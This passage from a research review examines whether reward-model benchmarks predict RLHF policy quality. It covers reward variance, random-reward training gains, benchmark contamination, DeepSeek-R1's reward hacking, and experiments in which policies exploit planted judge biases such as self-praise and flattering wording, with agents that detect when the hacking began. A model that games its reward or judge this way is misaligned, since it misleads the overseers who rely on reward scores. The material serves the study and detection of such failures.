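$J$ is the average reference reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the substitute, and $\pi^{*}$ is the policy trained on the reference itself. A value of 1 means the substitute worked as well as the reference, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 57% for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. So accuracy is useful under PPO, but it leaves more than half of the variation between policies unexplained.

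The contrast between best-of-N and PPO was sharper within math alone. Reward models' accuracy on math prompts correlated with downstream math results at 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training. If so, a developer can't assume that a reward model's strength in one area will show up in the policy's scores there.

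Pairs with similar accuracy also behaved differently as optimization increased. The reference score hardly fell under any of the substitutes when one reward model was the reference, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them when another was. The team derived how much overoptimization to expect at a given accuracy if a reward model's errors were independent random noise. Several pairs departed from this relationship, so some of the errors were probably more systematic.

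All ten reward models in this experiment share an architecture and most of their training data, so the experiment would not detect a preference for flattery that they all shared. The two-reward-model check by Bai and colleagues has the same limitation.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. On all three, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

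This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The team evaluated the policies with separate reward models that were only 70 to 78% accurate, about the same as the best used in training. They also compared many runs and highlighted the top performers. When many reward models have middling accuracy and only a few are near the maximum, a middling one will often come first by luck. The study also stopped training once a policy had moved too far from its starting point, so it provides little evidence about overoptimization in longer runs.

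### Reward variance

Another possible explanation is the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. Razin and colleagues measure it with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

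The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. Low variance gives the training algorithm little reason to prefer one answer to another, so the policy changes slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as

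$$\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}.$$

In this example, the variance differs by a factor of 1,600, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 12, other things being equal. Multiplying every score by ten would also raise the variance, so the team put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale first.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against seven reward signals, using a strong public reward model as the reference. After one pass through the data, the increase in reference reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94, so both properties matter.

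The negative figure for accuracy needs care because one of the seven signals was a perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues had deliberately flattened to give it low variance. Including such an extreme case is bound to make accuracy look bad. They acknowledge that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared.

Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers well but give another policy's answers almost equal scores. This could help explain why the reward models built on Llama Instruct failed with a Tulu policy, but Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance for their 17 runs, so that remains a guess. Variance could also explain the cluster around 60, because it mostly affects how fast a policy improves. With enough training, policies that improve at different speeds may all reach the same level.

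A reward model can have high variance and still be untrustworthy. One that scores flattering answers far above plain ones has high variance, and a policy will quickly learn flattery from it. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the reference reward did not rise to match. In longer runs against imperfect reward models, the reference reward levels off sooner and can start to fall, even when those reward models gave the fastest early progress.

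### Benchmarks that track overoptimization

Instead of predicting policy scores directly, a benchmark could try to predict how badly a reward model will overoptimize. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for math, where the reference reward is simply whether the answer is correct. They let each of 14 reward models choose among up to 1,024 answers to a problem, then plotted two curves against the distance from the starting policy. One curve, $f$, is the reference reward of the chosen answers, and the other, $g$, is the score from the reward model under test. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves, divided by the area under the reference curve:

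$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the measured range. If $\gamma$ is 0, the reward model's score matched the reference throughout that range. Because of the absolute value, $\gamma$ rises whether the reward model overrates or underrates the answers.

The measure predicted PPO results fairly well, accounting for more than 70% of the variation between policies. But testing one reward model took over 500,000 model calls, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 less compute-intensive benchmark designs to see which tracked $\gamma$ best.

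The design closest to the original RewardBench used human-written solutions as the right answers and GPT-4 solutions as the wrong ones, and it accounted for only 1 to 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well just by scoring shorter answers higher. The best design accounted for 84 to 94% of the variation. It compared three right answers with three wrong ones from a variety of models and gave credit only if every right answer scored higher than every wrong one.

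The designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design accounted for about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in PPO scores, while another accounted for 83% of the variation in PPO scores. Kim and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. With only 14 reward models, the gap could also be due to chance. Either way, their advice to use $\gamma$ as a check on a benchmark and not as the goal seems sensible.

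Their setting is also unusually favorable, because a fixed answer key supplies the reference reward for each of the 1,024 answers. When the team extended the method to safety, they needed an LLM judge to decide whether the policy had refused or complied. The fit there was no longer statistically significant, although the ranking of reward models still agreed moderately well with the results. For honesty or sycophancy, the reference rewards would have to come from people or another model, and both have their own biases.

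### 12,190 votes on nine reward models

Frick and colleagues tested their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against human judgment instead of task scores. They used each of nine popular reward models to choose DPO training pairs for a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the Llama model generated 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one of the 16 drawn at random by rank became the rejected one.

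They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The policies scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. With a gap of 44 points, voters would choose the best policy over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the policies were clearly better than the original, and another four scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, scored lowest.

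These are the main measurements that Frick and colleagues compared with the votes:

| Measurement of the reward model | How well it predicted the votes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual human preferences | Best overall, with a correlation of 0.77 |
| Accuracy, emphasizing the weakest categories of prompt | Up to 0.80 |
| Picking correct answers on five verifiable benchmarks | Well on average; math was the best single benchmark |
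| Ranking 20 language models in the same order as people | Almost no correlation |
| Score on the original RewardBench | Negative correlation |

The fourth row is surprising, but a judge can rank whole models correctly and still make many mistakes on individual answers. Ranking models averages over thousands of answers, which cancels many of those mistakes, while training depends on individual answers. In the scores from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same project, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models on hard prompts better than any of the other eight reward models, with a correlation of 0.95. But it was the least accurate of the nine at choosing the answer that a person preferred, at 56.6%, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom.

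The result for the weakest categories is consistent with overseer exploitation. If a reward model is reliable on most prompts but poor on one kind, the policy can easily gain reward on that kind, and an average over all prompts can hide the weakness. Frick and colleagues offer this explanation, but they did not examine the policies for signs of exploitation.

Accuracy predicted policy quality in these experiments, unlike in the PPO experiments, and part of the difference probably comes from the training method. In this use of DPO, the reward model scores only answers from the starting policy, not those the policy generates later. That makes it closer to best-of-N, where accuracy is also a good predictor. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may lead to more overoptimization, and that measures such as the end score might then matter more. The kind of accuracy also matters, since the original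 RewardBench measures it on pairs that are less like the answers a reward model scores in training.

The votes also have a weakness, because people often prefer longer answers. The benchmark includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which rewards length. On hard prompts it agreed with human voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine real reward models did. On the verifiable benchmarks it chose the correct answer 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A reward model can therefore score reasonably well on human preferences with a rule that a policy could exploit by writing more.

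Reward models should be tested on correctness as well as human preference. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, human-preference accuracy became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures remained as predictive as before. A reward model can also rank very differently on the two kinds of measure. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was second from last among the nine reward models at predicting human choices on hard prompts but second best at recognizing correct answers, and its policy came fourth in the vote.

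*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improves the prediction of downstream results by narrowing the target. The two answers in each pair are similar in general quality and differ mainly in whether they meet one user's particular needs. Scores on these pairs correlated better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier personalization benchmarks did. The closer match is not surprising, because the team judged the trained policies by the same kind of personal criteria used to build the benchmark. A similar benchmark for sycophancy would need pairs that differ mainly in whether the answer gives in to the user, and a test of the same behavior in the trained policy.

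## Random rewards that raised math scores

Benchmark averages respond only weakly to the quality of a reward model, and a math score can rise even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's math model. In one run, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and gained 21.4 points in 300 steps. With correct rewards, it gained 29.1 points.

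The team tried five rewards on this model:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won this vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any content in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

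Only the random reward is completely uninformative. The format reward trains the model to finish with an answer in the requested form. Many of the incorrect labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding them may still favor mostly sound reasoning.

With random rewards, the Llama and OLMo models stayed roughly level or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

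### How a coin flip can change a policy

For each problem, the policy wrote 16 answers. GRPO turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, using the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

If eight of the sixteen answers win the coin flip, they get +1 and become more likely, while the other eight get −1 and become less likely. The policy moves toward whatever the winning answers happen to have in common, so even a meaningless reward changes it, though the next flips push it in a different direction.

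Random rewards don't favor right answers, even when most of the answers are right. If 12 of 16 answers are right, the coin flips reward about six of them and penalize the other six. The average push is zero, so a lasting improvement must come from either luck or some asymmetry in the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues proposed that the asymmetry comes from *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Their setup made eight updates from each batch. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. For each token, GRPO maximizes

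$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in these experiments. Under a random reward, this works as follows:

1. While $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, pushes from lucky and unlucky answers cancel on average.
2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from lucky answers but keeps the downward push from unlucky ones, so the token's probability tends to fall back.
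3. Below 0.8, clipping removes only the downward push, so the probability tends to recover.

The limits are proportional to the token's original probability. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach, so clipping never pushes it back down. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024. Common tokens can therefore gain probability more easily than rare ones, and the policy shifts toward what it already tends to do.

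When the team switched clipping off, random rewards produced no meaningful improvement on average, although a few runs still reached high scores. The team also avoided clipping in other runs by making only one update per batch. Those runs stayed steady but had only an eighth as many updates, which weakens the comparison.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

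That calculation is not decisive, because it compares the sizes of the two parts rather than their averages. Under a random reward, only the unclipped part averages zero, so the correction could still have a small but consistent effect that adds up over many updates. The conflicting runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but both teams found large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed, so neither result is conclusive.

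### Amplified habits

If training strengthens existing habits, it will raise the score only when those habits lead to correct answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

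Some arithmetic shows how much this could explain. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, the shift toward code would have raised the overall score to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5,$$

a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of what the team observed. The actual problems that switched to code may have been easier or harder than average, so this is only a rough estimate.

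Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making the model begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the team withheld it from any answer containing Python. But the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score just as much with this restriction as without it, so code can't be the only useful habit, and avoiding repetition seems to be another.

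Other models don't need code to improve, either. *Mirage or Method?*, a 2025 study of how well models match their training tasks, found that Llama improved with spurious rewards on two kinds of logic problem while almost never writing code.

### A low starting score

Gaining 20 points may also have been unusually easy for this model. Its score depended heavily on the prompt, and a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, 2 points below the score after training with coin-flip rewards. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect.

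Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, reported lower starting scores than official releases or standardized evaluations did. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified one cause as the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's question and the model's reply. The untrained model scored much higher without the template, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that score.

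So a large part of the 21.4 points probably reflects ability that the initial test didn't elicit. This makes the result less impressive, but it doesn't explain why random rewards moved the policy in the right direction.

### Contamination

Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues tested for this *contamination* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue:

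| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer from the partial problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: rest of problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: correct answer from the partial problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500. A model can't reliably solve a problem whose last 40% is missing unless it has seen the problem before, and the drop to zero on the newer benchmark rules out the possibility that Qwen is simply good at guessing how math problems end.

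To test whether memorization caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

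The experiment supports contamination as the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 problems in ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one kind of problem may not help with the other. The correct reward also differed, because it gave partial credit for close answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on incorrect labels, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The team traced the retrieval of memorized answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model.

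They then built an audit in which a small classifier reads the activity in layer 19. If the classifier detects signs of a leaked problem, the audit halves the activity of 50 neurons. They ran the audit on 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterward. The classifier flagged 79 of them, and weakening the neurons made the model get 19 wrong again. The classifier flagged none of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

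The audit therefore ties about 15% of the new successes to this memory shortcut. The true share may be higher, because Yan and colleagues found signs that other layers also store part of the memorized material. But they treated every problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion, since some may have changed because the model adopted a better format or wrote more code.

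### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, a correct reward gives the right answers a total push of $n(G-n)/G$. With coin flips, the amount of this push that training loses has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{variance}=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

With 16 answers, the variance is 1 when eight are right but only 0.44 when 14 are right. This could explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training.

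It doesn't explain why their scores rise. On average, the entire useful push is lost, so nothing remains to favor right answers. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two right answers out of 16 should be as stable as one with 14.

A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the run collapsed. It also improved with clipping, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen models. The team reports that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment can't rule out contamination as a contributing cause. But contamination alone isn't enough to produce the effect, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains.

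### Random reward as a probe

The best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorized. The checkpoints came from ordinary pretraining and from mid-training, a later phase with more high-quality and task-focused text.

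| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | Not compared here | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight random-reward runs from the early mid-training checkpoint reached 59.0 to 77.5%, and they account for most of the average gain. The average change also varied widely across 12 mid-training checkpoints, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

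A second experiment tested whether better models gain more only because they write more correct answers for the random rewards to reinforce. The team trained both checkpoints in the table on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves.

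Mao and colleagues also replaced the math problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, one checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training prompts contained no problems to learn from, so the instruction probably helped bring out a skill the model already had.

The 68.5% was the best result of 32 runs. Picking the best run requires an answer key, so the selection used information about correctness that the random rewards did not contain. Average gains are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

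### Where the dispute stands

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested clipping as one source but left the exact mechanism to future work. Their February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of errors in automatic rewards, describes the question as still open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Several causes probably contribute to the higher scores. Leaked test questions and a poor prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B unusual room to improve on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's useful habits without teaching it which answers are right. Mao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that leaked questions explain every case. The role of clipping is the least certain.

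All of these explanations could hold even if the reward contained no information about the answers, so a higher math score alone does not show that the reward was informative. The experiment is not a case of overseer exploitation, because the reward was a coin flip that no kind of answer could influence. But it weakens one common reason for trusting an overseer, because if a math score can rise by 21.4 points with a random reward, a similar rise with a learned reward model is weak evidence that the reward model is good.

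Three controls make such a result easier to interpret:

- **A random-reward run.** The developer repeats the training with coin flips and compares the gains. In the original experiment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points beyond random ones. With a learned reward model, shuffling its scores among the answers to each prompt would serve the same purpose. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, and the large differences between seeds mean that one control run isn't enough. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend this kind of control as a diagnostic.
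- **Problems newer than the model.** These rule out memorized test answers. The sets are often small, though: one question on a 30-question AIME exam is worth 3.3 points. They also expire, since a later model may have trained on them. Generated problems avoid both limits but cover a narrower range of skills.
- **Several model families.** Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use little or no labeled data. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Testing more families multiplies the cost, and a shared weakness in their training data could still mislead.

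## Two cases where task scores did fall: DeepSeek-R1 and planted judge biases

A rising task score is weak evidence that a reward is sound, but a score that falls while the reward rises is stronger evidence that something has gone wrong. Task scores fell while rewards rose in a training run at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made DeepSeek-R1, and in experiments where researchers planted a known bias in an LLM judge.

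### DeepSeek-R1's mix of rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, using only rule-based rewards. It gave equal weight to a reward for correctness and a reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

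Rules can't grade an essay or a piece of advice, so the last round of training for R1 added up several rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

- $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ comes from the same kind of rules as before and applies to math, coding and logic problems.
- $R_{\text{general}}$ comes mainly from one of two reward models, depending on the prompt. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers and reads only the final summary of each answer. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe, and reads the reasoning as well.
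- $R_{\text{language}}$ is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It discourages the model from switching between Chinese and English.

### A rising reward and a falling coding score

The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run of about 700 steps that used the helpfulness reward model. The reward rose while the policy's success rate on competition programming problems from Codeforces fell. The team calls this reward hacking and attributes it to systematic errors in the reward model, which led the policy toward high-scoring answers that people would not prefer.

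This case shows that task scores can reveal a bad reward model. The Codeforces score fell when training on helpfulness went wrong, even though Codeforces problems don't test helpfulness.

The evidence is limited, though. The Codeforces axis runs only from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall can't be much more than 8 percentage points. The plot shows one run, with no matching run that left out the helpfulness reward. It also has no human ratings to show whether people liked the later answers less. The team doesn't say which errors the policy exploited.

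In response, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. This gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model but does not fix the reward model's errors. The team calls reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

The scores after each stage of R1's training show what the different kinds of training did:

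| | Dev1: imitating a few thousand examples | Dev2: rule-based rewards | Dev3: imitating about 800,000 examples | R1: mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, math | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, math | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating, coding | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, chat | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
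| Arena-Hard, chat | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The round with rule-based rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. The final round improved chat the most, but it also raised the Codeforces rating by 283 points, even though it included the type of reward that accompanied a falling Codeforces score in the plotted run.

This doesn't show that 400 steps of preference rewards were harmless. The final round rewarded correct code throughout, which could have outweighed any damage from the helpfulness reward. Separating the two effects would require scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, but the table doesn't include them. Only three of the 21 scores fell in the final round. Two versions of MMLU fell by 0.2 points each, and a test of factual recall in Chinese fell by 3.2.

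### Other reasons for a score to fall

A task score can also fall when a reward works as intended, so a lower coding score doesn't always mean reward hacking. DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model and found that it kept the reasoning in one language, left math performance about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. The team kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

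The order of training matters too. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes a slight loss of reasoning ability when RLHF followed training with verifiable rewards. The reward model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it. The team addressed the loss by combining the two kinds of training in one phase. The policy could have been exploiting the reward model, but it may instead have lost some of its earlier training while learning something else.

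Preference training can also help with reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of NVIDIA models, puts RLHF before math and coding training because RLHF makes answers less wordy and repetitive. The model is then more likely to finish a hard problem within a fixed length limit. A higher math score after RLHF may therefore mean only that answers got shorter.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B policy in the same way against each of two LLM judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but the policy's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

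The setup was otherwise the same, so the choice of judge is the likely cause. Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B more often made the right choice for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it contained a bulleted list. On RewardBench 2, this happened in 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Two judges are too few to establish the link. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them.

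### A judge with a planted bias

When a judge's errors are natural, as in these cases, it is hard to say which error a policy exploited or when it started. Wang and colleagues solved this problem by adding an error of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the training reward as

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 \text{ in the main runs.}$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well an answer meets the rubric. A second judge checks only for one planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. Training uses only the sum, but the researchers record both parts.

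They planted four biases, one per run:

- a lexical bias toward certain wording, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free"
- a format bias toward a three-part layout
- a tone bias toward warm closing phrases
- a self-praise bias toward answers that commend themselves

The team used GRPO to train a small policy model, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of health questions. They tested each of the four biases on both datasets, for a total of eight runs.

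In six runs the policy learned to produce the planted feature, and the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. In the other two (the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench), the policy did not exploit the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them in time. A judge can therefore have a large bias that never shows up in a particular training run.

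The clean judge is only a stand-in for true quality, and it still has any natural biases of the underlying model. As a check, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 sampled training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The researchers used the same rubrics as the judge, so this check could not reveal a flaw in the rubrics.

### Dating the start of the hacking

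The first signal is the *reward gap*, the average difference between the training reward and the clean score at step $t$. Since the two differ only by the bonus, the gap is also a simple count:

$$G(t) = \text{average of } \big(J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{clean}}\big) = 0.5 \times \text{share of answers with the feature}.$$

A gap of 0.10 means that the second judge found the feature in 20% of answers.

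The second signal is the share of high-scoring answers, those with a training reward of at least 0.99, that contain the feature. The team detected the feature by matching text patterns. An answer that gets the bonus can reach 0.99 with a clean score of 0.49, while an answer without it needs a clean score of 0.99. Because this favors answers with the feature, the signal shows what the reward is reinforcing, not how common the feature is overall.

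The team smoothed both signals over five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. To avoid relying on one arbitrary pair of thresholds, they tried all 12 combinations of three gaps (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four shares (15, 20, 25 and 30%). They used the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
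|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, probably because ordinary learning initially pushed the policy away from them. Hacking also began earlier with a larger bonus. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

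Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which the policy was slow to exploit because the layout was hard for it to produce. When the team asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

The onset rule identifies when the shortcut starts to spread, whether or not the clean score falls. The harm to quality could begin earlier or later.

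### Finding the onset from training logs

A developer dealing with a natural bias has no clean score for comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detection agent, RHDA, that is given only the information in an ordinary training log, which includes the step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, writes code to measure how common it is, then narrows down when it spread.

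They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three answers, including the reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps:

| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs missed | Approximate cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
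| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

RHDA was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the onset was gradual. The second row uses the same underlying model, so RHDA's advantage over it comes from its tools and search procedure. The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, even when it was shown the scores. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and only a comparison over time shows that nearly every answer has started to end that way.

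The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than at explaining it. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, it called the problem "length inflation", although it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. The test covered only the six runs in which hacking occurred and left out the other two, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. A developer would need to know that rate before letting such an agent stop a training run.

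### What the benchmarks registered

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on ordinary benchmarks. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions, while WritingBench, like Arena-Hard, relies on an LLM judge. These are the results after training on VerInstruct:

| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean training | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
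| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

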